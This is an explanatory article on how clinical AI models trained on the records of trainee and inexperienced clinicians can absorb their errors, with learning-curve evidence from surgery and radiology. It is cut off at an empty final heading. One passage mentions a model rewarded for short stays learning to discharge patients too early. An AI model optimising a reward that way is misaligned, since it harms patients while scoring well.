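# Training clinical AI on records from clinicians who are still learning

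## What do medical AI systems learn from clinicians' records?

Clinical AI systems are computer models that suggest diagnoses, tests, drugs or surgical movements, and many of them learn from records of what clinicians did in earlier cases. For example, a trainee (a doctor in supervised training, such as an intern, resident or fellow) sees a patient with a fever and low blood pressure, suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders antibiotics and two litres of fluid. The attending, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, later countersigns the order, which makes it less clear whose decision it was. A developer then extracts the hospital's records, and the order becomes one line in a training set. Training penalises the model for predicting anything else for that patient. The training set doesn't record whether two litres was the right amount or how many septic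 patients the trainee had treated before.

A trainee's decision may well be right, but some are wrong, and a large hospital produces millions of such records. Whether the clinician's inexperience passes into the model depends a good deal on how the model uses the record. It can copy the decision, infer the goal behind it, or combine it with what later happened to the patient, and each method relies on the clinician in a different way.

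All three start from demonstrations. A demonstration is a training example that records a clinician's decision or action and the situation in which the clinician took it. From demonstrations, the model usually learns a policy, which here means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Clinicians have policies in this sense too. If the trainee gives fluids to nine in ten patients with fever and low blood pressure, that is part of the trainee's policy, even if the trainee couldn't state it.

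Clinicians' records are an incomplete account of what happened. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a recorded action may be an order that nobody carried out. Records capture even less of the situation the clinician faced. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure, notes that even the full set of recorded measurements may leave out bedside assessments. If a doctor gave extra fluid because the patient's skin was cold and mottled, the data may show no reason for it.

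### Copying the decision

Behavioural cloning means training a model to predict the action the clinician took, treating the record as the right answer. Write $s_i$ for the situation in record $i$, $a_i$ for the clinician's action, and $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training looks for the values of $\theta$ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

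Here $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the action the clinician took. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the formula by multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded actions and taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum that the same $\theta$ still maximizes. The penalty for each record is $-\ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. This is about 0.1 if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so training adjusts the model more strongly to reduce the larger penalty.

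Suppose 100 records describe nearly identical patients, of whom 70 received two litres of fluid and 30 received one. Training sets the model's probability $p$ of giving two litres to the value that maximises $70 \ln p + 30 \ln(1-p)$, which is $p = 0.7$. The model therefore reproduces the split among the clinicians, whichever dose was better, because the cloning objective does not include the patient's health. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) states the general result that this objective amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the demonstrator's policy and the model's.

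The literature seems to give two answers on whether learning from clinicians' records assumes that the clinicians are competent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a model can learn a decision rule from enough pairs of situations and actions without any assumption that the actions are optimal. *Smart Imitator*, a paper on imperfect clinical decisions, describes early clinical imitation methods as copying every action on the assumption that it was optimal. The two answers are compatible because predicting what a clinician will do is different from recommending it. A model can predict a bad doctor's actions as accurately as a good one's, so the assumption of competence enters only when a hospital shows the prediction to somebody as a recommendation.

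In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the records of 57,624 Stanford patients to recommend orders by predicting which ones a physician would place within the next day. They acknowledged that physicians' decisions are "not a true gold standard" because physicians make mistakes.

Models that read medical images learn in much the same way when their labels come from doctors. If a radiologist labels a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, training moves the model towards that opinion, whether or not it is correct. A label from a biopsy would depend on a pathologist's judgement instead of the radiologist's.

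Surgical robots can also train on demonstrations. A recording pairs the camera image and instrument positions with the surgeon's next movement, which the model learns to produce. Cloning has an extra weakness here because each movement affects the next. If the robot places a needle slightly off, it ends up in a position that few demonstrations cover, so its next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Santana adds that human demonstrators hesitate and overshoot, so even a perfect copy can perform worse than the demonstrator intended.

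### Inferring the goal

A trainee who gives fluid has a goal, such as raising the blood pressure, protecting the kidneys, or getting through the night without calling the attending. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. Researchers write these goals as a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. They then use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose the actions that collect the most reward over time, to find a policy that serves those goals. In principle, if the model recovers what a doctor wanted, it might find a better way to achieve it than the doctor did.

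To reason backwards from choices to goals, researchers need an account of how goals produce choices. Perfect rationality is the simplest candidate, and it breaks at once. If a doctor with the true goals could never choose a worse action, then a single slip in the record would rule the true goals out. Most researchers therefore treat the clinician as Boltzmann-rational: choosing better actions more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in their value, but not always choosing the best one. In symbols,

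$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, counting the rewards that follow later, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the clinician picks the better action. With two actions whose values differ by one point, a clinician with $\beta = 0$ picks the better one half the time, which is guessing. At $\beta = 1$ the share is 73%, and at $\beta = 3$ it is 95%. As $\beta$ grows without limit the clinician becomes perfectly rational.

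*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes a principled case for this formula. If an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy of all the distributions that fit. This means it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses.

The researcher then proposes a reward function, works out $Q$ for every action, and uses the formula to compute how probable the recorded decisions would be. The researcher repeats this for many candidate functions and gives more weight to those that make the recorded decisions probable. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied this method to intensive care clinicians' decisions at a Boston hospital about when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. They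 listed seven possible components of the goal, such as stable vital signs and less time on the ventilator, and inferred the weight of each from the decisions.

Treatment records have been described as "presumably optimal", a much stronger assumption than cloning needs to predict what clinicians do. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) presents demonstrations from an expert who acts optimally as a standard part of the method. The Boltzmann formula relaxes this assumption by allowing for mistakes, but only if they scatter around a correct judgement and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. A trainee who has never learned that a drug helps will repeatedly avoid it. Under the formula, the most likely explanation is that the trainee places a low value on what the drug achieves, so a gap in knowledge is mistaken for a preference.

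*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when their goals are known, it cannot be used to recover the right goals from behaviour alone. The paper proposes a different model of human choice that allows for consistent mistakes. This model predicted people's behaviour better in the experiments, but the paper leaves its use for inferring goals to later work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case most relevant here, in which a person is still learning while their behaviour is being observed. It calls the usual assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation in this case.

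Even a skilled clinician's records don't fully determine the clinician's goal because, as Zare and colleagues note, a policy can be optimal for infinitely many reward functions. The formula above is also ambiguous, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves each probability unchanged. A careful doctor with mild preferences could therefore leave the same record as a careless doctor with strong ones.

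### Learning from what happened to the patient

Hospitals also record whether the patient got better. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past situations, actions and outcomes to train a policy without trying new actions on anyone. The developers choose the reward function, usually basing it on outcomes. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) describes a typical setup for sepsis. The data cover 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. At each step the clinician had 25 options, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. At the end of the record, the model receives a reward of 15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died.

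The reward arrives late, and the model has to carry it back to the decisions that led there. A common method, Q-learning, updates its estimates with

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the patient's next recorded situation, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The final step before a survivor's discharge gains value first, then the step before that, and repeated passes through the data spread the value back to the first night. The finished policy picks the action with the highest $Q$. Zhao's review lists work of this kind on sepsis, anaesthesia and the choice of laboratory tests. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes another example, EZ-Vent, which recommends ventilator settings and learned from more than 26,000 ventilated cases.

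This method can work even when clinicians make poor decisions. Those decisions can even help, since records of patients who received too little fluid and fared badly are evidence of what too little fluid does. But the method requires two other conditions, and clinical records often meet neither.

A model can learn that an action is better only if the data contain that action. If no trainee in the hospital ever gave an early vasopressor to a certain kind of patient, the records hold no outcomes for it, and any value the model assigns is a guess. Zhao warns that a learned policy may favour rare actions where the data offer the least support. Developers respond with conservative methods, many of which keep the policy close to what clinicians did. That is sensible, but it also leads the policy to reproduce the clinicians' habits.

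The records must also contain the reasons for treatment. Zhao notes that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. If doctors give the highest doses to patients who look close to death, high doses will appear to kill. The same problem distorts comparisons between junior and senior doctors. If attendings take over the most difficult patients, more deaths will follow their decisions than the trainees', and a model without good information on case mix (how sick or difficult a clinician's patients are) could learn to rate the trainees' decisions as better.

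*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) observes that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the reward function because the model cannot safely explore. In Zhao's example, a reward for short stays can teach a model to discharge patients too early. Most of the studies Zhao reviews are retrospective, and a high score on old records is not evidence that a policy would improve care.

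### Error, experience and skill

Whether a model learns a mistake from clinicians' records depends partly on how many clinicians make it. Random errors vary between clinicians and occasions. For example, a tired intern might misread a potassium result and order a supplement that the patient does not need, but another doctor on another night would read it correctly. In a large sample, such errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors are made by many clinicians in the same situation, such as when a whole year of interns prescribes antibiotics for bacteria in the urine of older patients who have no symptoms. More data does not cancel these errors, and it makes a model trained to imitate these clinicians more confident in them.

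Fully trained clinicians also make systematic errors. Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, trained a model to imitate the diagnoses and orders from 707,598 primary care visits. They warned that where clinicians as a group under-recognise a disease or treat some patients unequally, a model that imitates them can reproduce the pattern at scale. They named dementia, osteoporosis and depression as conditions to watch.

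How much of this comes from inexperience is a separate question, and everyday language often blurs experience with skill. Experience here means only the number of earlier cases or years in practice, so a resident who has removed 40 gallbladders has an experience of 40 cases. Skill means the measured quality of a clinician's decisions or actions, such as how often a surgeon injures the bile duct in patients of similar difficulty. Experience only partly predicts skill, and a surgeon with 2,000 operations may have worse results than a colleague with 200.

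A learning curve shows how the quality of a clinician's work changes with the number of cases they have handled. For example, a surgeon's complication rate may fall over the first hundred operations and then level off. The steeper the curve, the worse the early work is compared with later work, and the more a developer who trains on early cases has to correct.

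## How much do surgeons improve with experience?

Some of the best evidence comes from radical prostatectomy, the removal of the whole prostate to treat cancer. Researchers have measured its learning curve in three large groups of patients, one for each way of doing the operation. Surgeons improved a good deal with experience in two of the groups and hardly at all in the third.

The operation suits this kind of research because a blood test shows whether it worked. Prostate tissue makes a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA), so the level should fall to almost nothing once the prostate is gone. If it rises again, which doctors call a biochemical recurrence, some cancer has probably survived. Not every man who has a recurrence will die of prostate cancer, but it comes before any visible spread and often leads to more treatment.

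### The curve for open surgery

*The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco and colleagues, 2007) studied 7,765 men who had open surgery to remove the prostate, performed by 72 surgeons at four American academic hospitals between 1987 and 2003. The predicted chance of cancer recurrence within five years was 17.9% for patients whose surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% for those whose surgeon had done 250. The difference of 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.1) amounts to about one extra recurrence for every 14 men treated by the less experienced surgeons. The predicted risk fell steeply at first and only began to level off at around 250 operations.

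For each patient, the researchers recorded experience as the number of radical prostatectomies the surgeon had done before that patient's operation. One surgeon's patients therefore fall at many points along the learning curve. The count started with the surgeon's first case after residency, or after a fellowship (an optional period of specialised training after residency) if the surgeon did one, according to *Variations among experienced surgeons in cancer control after open radical prostatectomy* (Bianco, Vickers and colleagues, 2010), which used the same data. So a surgeon with 10 earlier operations in the count was a fully qualified doctor, whom a hospital's records would list as an attending. Most of the improvement the researchers measured happened after formal training had ended.

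Patients also differ, and a fair comparison has to adjust for case mix. The researchers did this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of experience while holding the patients' characteristics constant. Their version gives the probability of recurrence by time $t$ as

$$P(\text{recurrence by } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/\alpha)^{-k}}, \qquad \ln \alpha = f(n) + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

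Here $\alpha$ is the time by which half of such patients would have had a recurrence, and $k$ sets how the risk is spread over the years. The $x$ terms describe the patient by PSA before surgery, the stage and grade of the cancer, and the year of the operation. The number of earlier operations, $n$, enters through $f$, a smooth curve made of several cubic pieces. This curve can fit quick improvement, slow improvement or none, whereas a straight line would assume the same gain from every case. To draw the learning curve, the researchers used the model to make predictions for an average patient, changing only $n$. The 17.9% is therefore a prediction for a typical man, not the observed recurrence rate among the men whom novices treated.

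The year of the operation matters because PSA screening spread during the study and doctors began to find cancers earlier. Surgeons were gaining experience over the same years, so some of their apparent improvement could have come from healthier patients. This shift was largely over by 1995, and the result held when Vickers and colleagues included only men treated after that year.

A curve like this could also appear if no surgeon ever improved. Suppose weak surgeons struggle to attract patients and stop after 50 operations, while strong ones carry on to 500. The early part of the curve would then include both groups and the later part only the strong surgeons, so average results would get better. Vickers and Cronin (2010), in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve*, describe how the team checked for this by repeating the analysis with only those surgeons who had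 done at least 100 operations in total. Every surgeon in that group contributes to the first hundred cases, so early dropouts can't distort that part of the curve. The 2007 paper describes its finding as robust to such checks. Anyone deriving training weights from a learning curve would need to run the same check, because hospital records also include surgeons who stopped early.

### Keyhole and robotic surgery

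In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches a screen. *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009) covers 4,702 men operated on by 29 surgeons at seven institutions in Europe and North America. These surgeons improved about as much with experience as surgeons doing open surgery had, but took far longer.

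*The Surgical Learning Curve for Biochemical Recurrence After Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (Bravi, Dell'Oglio and colleagues, 2023) covers 8,101 men who had robot-assisted surgery from 46 surgeons at nine institutions between 2003 and 2021. The surgeon controls these robots throughout, unlike the robots that learn movements from demonstrations. When the surgeon had done 10 earlier operations, 82.5% of patients were free of recurrence at five years, compared with 82.7% after 250 operations and 84.1% after 1,000. The table gives these as recurrence rates to match the other two studies.

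| Earlier operations of this type | Open | Laparoscopic | Robot-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.9% | 17% | 17.5% |
| 250 | 10.7% | 16% | 17.3% |
| 750 | – | 9% | – |
| 1,000 | – | – | 15.9% |

*Predicted recurrence within five years for a typical patient*

Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns, because the studies defined recurrence differently. The study of open surgery required a PSA above 0.4 ng/ml followed by a higher reading, while the study of robotic surgery required two readings of at least 0.2 ng/ml, which catches more recurrences.

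The three estimates for the laparoscopic learning curve are uncertain. Only five of the 29 surgeons had done 250 or more of these operations, so the 9% depends on very few people. The confidence intervals at 10 and 250 operations are nearly the same (11% to 24% and 10% to 23%), and the researchers warn that surgeons may well have learned faster at the start than the central estimates show. The effect of experience lost statistical significance when they added the year of treatment to the model, but became significant again when they also accounted for whether the surgeon had done open prostatectomies before. When the researchers analysed the five busiest surgeons alone, they found a clear learning curve, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the result.

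In the robotic study, the overall relationship between experience and recurrence was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), although the confidence interval for the difference between 10 and 1,000 operations, 0.4 to 3.3 points, excludes zero. The paper's abstract gives 82.0% and 84.8% for the two ends of the curve. Even this larger gap of 2.8 points is less than half of what open surgeons gained in their first 250 cases.

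Adjusting for case mix mattered because the experienced surgeons had harder cases. The cancer had reached the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate, in 7% of the men whose surgeon had done at least 500 operations and 4% of those whose surgeon had done fewer than 100.

### Why the robotic curve might be flat

Bravi and colleagues suggest first that the robot makes the operation easier to learn. It gives the surgeon a magnified three-dimensional view and jointed instruments, and it removes hand tremor. Laparoscopic surgeons work with stiff instruments and little sense of touch, and open surgeons work deep in a narrow pelvis.

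They also suggest that robotic surgeons get better training before and during their first cases. Robotic surgery has structured curricula, simulators and objective measures of performance, and the camera records what the surgeon saw, so trainees and teachers can review the video together. This hypothesis is plausible, but the study had no information on how its surgeons had trained.

Both explanations assume that the novices were already good. The curve would also be flat if the experienced surgeons had not improved much, and Bravi and colleagues accept that this is possible. The recurrence rates can't show which is true because their definitions differ.

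The researchers may also have missed a real learning curve. When they looked only at men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate, experience did predict recurrence (p = 0.0001), but they did not publish that curve. Technique should matter most for these patients, since removing the whole prostate ought to cure them. Vickers and Cronin report that the most experienced surgeons doing open operations cured close to 100% of such men.

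Robotic surgeons had fewer positive surgical margins as they gained experience. A positive margin means that a pathologist found cancer at the cut edge of the removed tissue, which suggests that the surgeon left some behind. In Bravi and colleagues' data, 23% of patients had a positive margin when their surgeon had done fewer than 100 operations, compared with 17% when the surgeon had done 500 or more. *Positive surgical margins after anterior robot assisted radical prostatectomy*, a later study, found that this risk kept falling until around the 500th operation. In a commentary published by UroToday, the researchers suggested that the choice of patients might explain why recurrence did not fall too. The earlier robotic study left out men who had further treatment soon after surgery. If doctors gave that treatment more often after operations that had gone badly, the study would have excluded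 some of the novices' worst results.

A model builder's choice of outcome can therefore determine whether the same surgeons' early cases look worse than their later ones. The learning curve for one technique is also a poor guide to the curve for another, even for the same organ and disease.

### Surgeons with the same experience and different results

Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. Vickers and Cronin summarise a comparison of open surgeons with and without fellowship training. The two groups began with similar recurrence results, but only the fellowship-trained surgeons improved as they operated more. A fellowship may teach surgeons what to look for in their later cases, or the surgeons who choose fellowships may differ in other ways, such as where they go on to work. Either way, a count of 300 operations implies different recurrence results in the two groups. Oddly, the learning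 curve for positive margins did not differ between them, which led the researchers to suspect that surgeons learn to avoid positive margins and to prevent recurrence in different ways.

Experience with one operation can be associated with worse results in another. In the laparoscopic study, the predicted recurrence rate for a surgeon with 100 laparoscopic cases was 7.8% if the surgeon had never done the open operation and 20.1% if they had. This difference is larger than the difference between surgeons with 10 and 750 laparoscopic operations. Vickers and colleagues think that open surgeons may misread what they see through the laparoscope because they expect the anatomy to look as it does in open surgery. With 29 surgeons, the result could be partly due to chance or differences between hospitals, but it is a reason not to measure a surgeon's experience by adding up every operation on their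 record.

Bianco and colleagues tested whether surgeons with similar experience get similar results. They took the open-surgery model, which already accounted for case mix and the number of earlier operations, and added a separate term for each of 54 surgeons. These terms differed by more than would be expected from chance (p = 0.002), so surgeons with similar experience and case mix did not all get similar results. After adjustment, seven surgeons had recurrence rates below 10% and five had rates above 25%, a gap at least twice as large as the effect of going from 10 operations to 250.

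The comparison of surgeons the paper calls experienced included anyone with at least 40 operations in total. Among the ten surgeons with at least 250, the differences were still barely significant (p = 0.045), and the estimated spread was smaller. In patients treated after 1995, they were not significant (p = 0.3). Bianco and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller sample. When they randomly removed patients from the full data set until it was about as small, the result was significant only about 45% of the time. Real differences between experienced surgeons seem likely, but their size is uncertain.

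A recurrence can take years to appear, so a quicker measure of skill would be useful. The margin is the obvious candidate because a pathologist can report it soon after the operation. Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2010), in *The learning curve for surgical margins after open radical prostatectomy*, found that the probability of a positive margin fell from 40% for a surgeon with 10 earlier cases to 25% for one with 250. But when they compared surgeons in pairs, the surgeon with the better margin rate also had the better recurrence rate in only 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A developer who ranked surgeons by their margins would therefore often place a surgeon above one with a better recurrence rate.

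Watching surgeons operate may be a better way to judge their skill. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of a laparoscopic gastric bypass, an operation for obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose video it was, rated each one for technical skill on a scale from 1 to 5. The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared these ratings with complication rates in a register of 10,343 patients, adjusted for the patients' risk. Complications occurred in 14.5% of patients treated by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those treated by the highest-rated quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively.

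This is a striking result for a single video, especially since the surgeons chose which one to send and presumably didn't pick their worst. It doesn't prove that better hand movements prevented complications, since surgeons with good technique may also choose patients more carefully or work in better teams. But the raters were judging something close to skill, which case counts don't measure.

### Cumulative-sum charts and operating time

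The prostatectomy studies are unusual in their size and in what they measured. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* (Chahal, Aydin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 97 studies, 55 of which followed a single surgeon. The studies varied too much for the reviewers to combine their results. Reported learning curves for operating time in robot-assisted prostatectomy ranged from 10 to 250 cases.

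Some of that variation comes from the method of analysis. The simplest method is to plot the results and inspect them. Another is to divide a surgeon's cases into consecutive groups and compare the averages, but Bravi and colleagues point out that this can underestimate how long learning takes. If the last group is "more than 250 cases", for example, a surgeon who is still improving at the 400th case will seem to have levelled off at the 250th. Regression on the case number avoids this, though it needs a lot of data.

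For a single surgeon, researchers often use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. It keeps a running total of how far the results depart from what they expected:

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)$$

In a chart of complications, $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had a complication and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability of a complication for a similar patient. Suppose the expected risk is 10% for everyone. Each complication then raises the total by 0.9, and each operation without one lowers it by 0.1. A surgeon who has 6 complications in the first 30 operations reaches a total of 3. If the next 70 operations bring 7 complications, the expected number, the total is 3 again at the end. The line climbs while the surgeon has more complications than expected and then levels off, and the bend marks the end of the learning period. If $p_i$ depends on each patient's condition, the chart also adjusts for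 case mix.

The chart's reliability depends on the standard against which results are measured. Some researchers use the surgeon's own average, which forces the total to end at zero. The chart of any surgeon who improves will then rise to a peak somewhere in the middle and fall again. Readers may mistake that peak for the point of mastery, even if the surgeon kept improving long after it. Chance also produces runs of good and bad results, so researchers often add control limits, which are lines that the total should rarely cross unless performance has changed.

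*Structured surgical training in minimally invasive esophagectomy (MIE) increases textbook outcome* (2025) used risk-adjusted charts to follow a trainee and a trainer as they removed patients' gullets by keyhole surgery. The trainee's average operating time fell from 504 minutes in the first ten cases to 369 in the last ten. The trainer's also fell, from 436 to 331. Comparing a trainee with a senior surgeon who is still getting faster can therefore make the trainee's progress look slower than it is.

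Operating time was the most common measure in the studies that Chahal and colleagues reviewed. It is convenient because hospitals record it for every operation and it is available the same day. Every case adds information, whereas complications are rare and recurrences take years to appear. Operating time also carries some information about skill. In Birkmeyer and colleagues' study, the lowest-rated surgeons took 137 minutes on average and the highest-rated took 98.

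Surgeons can get faster without curing more patients. *Does the direct anterior learning curve persist after fellowship training?* (2026) compared junior and senior surgeons who replaced hips through a cut at the front of the joint. The junior surgeons, who had all learned the technique in a fellowship, were clearly slower. Within 90 days, 9.0% of their patients had complications, compared with 6.7% of the senior surgeons' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 operations in each group, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 6.8 percentage points or more. A large difference in safety is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a small one.

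A much larger study found the same pattern for pelvic organ prolapse, in which the womb, bladder or bowel bulges into the vagina. *Impact of surgeon experience on routine prolapse operations* (Nüssler, Eskildsen and colleagues, 2017) used a Swedish national register to study repairs of the front or back vaginal wall. Its main comparison covered 8,913 operations in which the surgeon worked without an assistant. Surgeons who did at least 24 prolapse operations a year took 29 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes for those who did six or fewer. But the researchers found no significant difference in complications, repeat operations, patient satisfaction or the share of patients cured after a year.

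Nüssler and colleagues think the repair often fails because the method relies on the patient's own weakened tissue, a problem that practice can't fix. They also chose healthy patients with simple cases, where a surgeon's experience matters less. The result is weaker because they measured experience as operations per year, so a surgeon who had done five a year for two decades counted as inexperienced. Complications also fell slightly with each step up in volume, from 16.0% to 13.5%, so a small benefit remains possible.

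The researchers also reported that less experienced surgeons did not get better results with an experienced assistant. That would matter a great deal for records of supervised trainees, but only 26 patients in the comparison had a highly experienced assistant, far too few to show whether supervision helps.

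## How much do diagnosticians and ward doctors improve with experience?

Radiologists who read mammograms raise fewer false alarms as they gain experience, and much of the improvement comes in their first few years. Senior doctors also read electrocardiograms more accurately than trainees do. On hospital wards, however, patients are about as likely to die just after new trainees arrive as at other times, and elderly patients do slightly worse under the oldest doctors than under the youngest.

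### Screening mammograms

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. The radiologist either clears it or recalls the woman for more tests, and her later health usually shows whether that was right. Researchers judge radiologists by their sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and by their false-positive rate, the share of women without cancer whom they recall.

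American researchers studied 231 radiologists who read 1,599,610 film mammograms at 280 facilities between 1996 and 2005. They grouped the mammograms by how long the radiologist had been in practice and adjusted for case mix and for differences between radiologists. Among those without a fellowship in breast imaging, the odds of a false positive fell by 11% to 15% a year over the first three years, with no loss of sensitivity. Radiologists in their first year recalled 33 women for every cancer they found, compared with 24 for those with three years' experience and 19 for those with 20. The number fell more in the first few years than in the next 17.

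Radiologists with fellowship training showed no learning curve and met the desired standards in their first year. In open prostate surgery, only the fellowship-trained surgeons improved. This difference may depend partly on when experience starts being counted. Fellows in breast imaging read mammograms under supervision before their first year of independent practice, so they may have already made their fastest gains by then. Two radiologists with one year in practice can therefore produce labels of quite different quality.

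Solveig Roth Hoff and other Norwegian researchers measured radiologists' experience by the number of mammograms they had read as well as by years. They studied 2.3 million examinations read by 121 radiologists between 2006 and 2016, according to AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either flagged it, the case was discussed at a consensus meeting.

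| Screening mammograms read so far | Sensitivity | False positives before consensus | False positives after consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| 20,000 | 89% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | 88% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 180,000 | 85% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

*Reading performance in the Norwegian screening programme, by the radiologist's experience*

The false-positive rate nearly halved over the first 20,000 mammograms, while sensitivity stayed the same. This is a little surprising, since only radiologists with specialist training can join the screening programme and most had already diagnosed breast disease in other settings. Perhaps screening requires separate practice because nearly all the women are healthy.

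Before the consensus meeting, readers who had read 500 mammograms had a false-positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher than readers who had read 20,000. The meeting reduced the gap to about half a point. A model trained on individual readings would therefore learn from many of the inexperienced readers' false alarms, few of which would remain in the consensus decisions.

The number of mammograms a radiologist read each year mattered less. Sensitivity rose from 87% at 100 readings a year to 90% at 10,000. Hoff and colleagues concluded that readers did best with 4,000 to 10,000 a year and at least 20,000 in total.

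### Accuracy and threshold

A radiologist can reduce false positives by becoming more accurate at telling cancer from harmless tissue. They can also do so by raising their threshold for recalling anyone, but this usually means missing more cancers.

A standard model from signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each mammogram gives the reader some level of suspicion, and the reader recalls the woman if it exceeds a threshold $c$. Among healthy women, suspicion follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among women with cancer, the curve has the same shape but its mean is $d$. Then

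$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(d - c), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \Phi(-c)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The distance $d$ measures accuracy. A reader with $d = 2$ and $c = 1$ finds 84% of cancers and wrongly recalls 16% of healthy women. If the same reader lowers the threshold to 0.5, the figures become 93% and 31%. A more accurate reader with $d = 3$ and $c = 1.5$ also finds 93% of cancers but wrongly recalls only 7% of healthy women.

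For the Norwegian figures before consensus, the model gives $d = 2.7$ at 500 mammograms and 3.0 at 20,000. $d$ then stays at 3.0 up to 180,000, while the threshold keeps rising, from 1.8 to 2.0. By this model, radiologists became more accurate over their first 20,000 mammograms and after that only became stricter. The estimate at 180,000 is shaky, though, because the median radiologist had read 30,566 mammograms, so it probably depends on very few people. Radiologists at 180,000 also found more cancers per 1,000 women than those at 100,000, which a stricter threshold can't explain.

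The threshold can also fall. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), Molins, Macià and colleagues showed 28 readers the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Readers who spent more than a quarter of their working time on breast imaging found 86% of the cancers, compared with 78% for the rest. But they also flagged 35% of the healthy women, compared with 30% for the rest. In the model's terms, a little over half of the gain in sensitivity came from better accuracy and the rest from a lower threshold.

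Training can also shift the threshold at which radiologists call a mammogram abnormal. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read one set of mammograms with immediate feedback and then a second set. On the second set, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher, but their false-positive rate was also 15% higher. A summary measure of accuracy that does not depend on the threshold fell by 5.4%, while another, which also required radiologists to mark the right spot, rose by 11%. The two sets contained different mammograms, so some of these changes may be due to differences in difficulty.

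*Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004) found no evidence that radiologists who had more experience or read more mammograms performed better overall. It suggested that experience might instead change the threshold for calling a mammogram positive. The study had 124 radiologists, about half as many as the later American study. If most of the gain comes in the first three years, a sample with few beginners could easily miss it.

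The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu made the same distinction for pneumonia in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022). They used chest X-rays from emergency departments in American veterans' hospitals, where chance largely determines which radiologist reads a patient's X-ray. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If they differed only in their thresholds, they would have missed fewer, so some radiologists must be worse at telling who has pneumonia. The economists estimated that differences in skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnosis.

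They also pointed out that a less skilled radiologist has a good reason to use a lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. Missing a case is usually worse than a false alarm, so someone who often can't tell whether an X-ray shows pneumonia should call more of them positive. A trainee who does this may be deciding sensibly given what they can see, but many of the resulting labels will still be wrong.

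### What a model would copy

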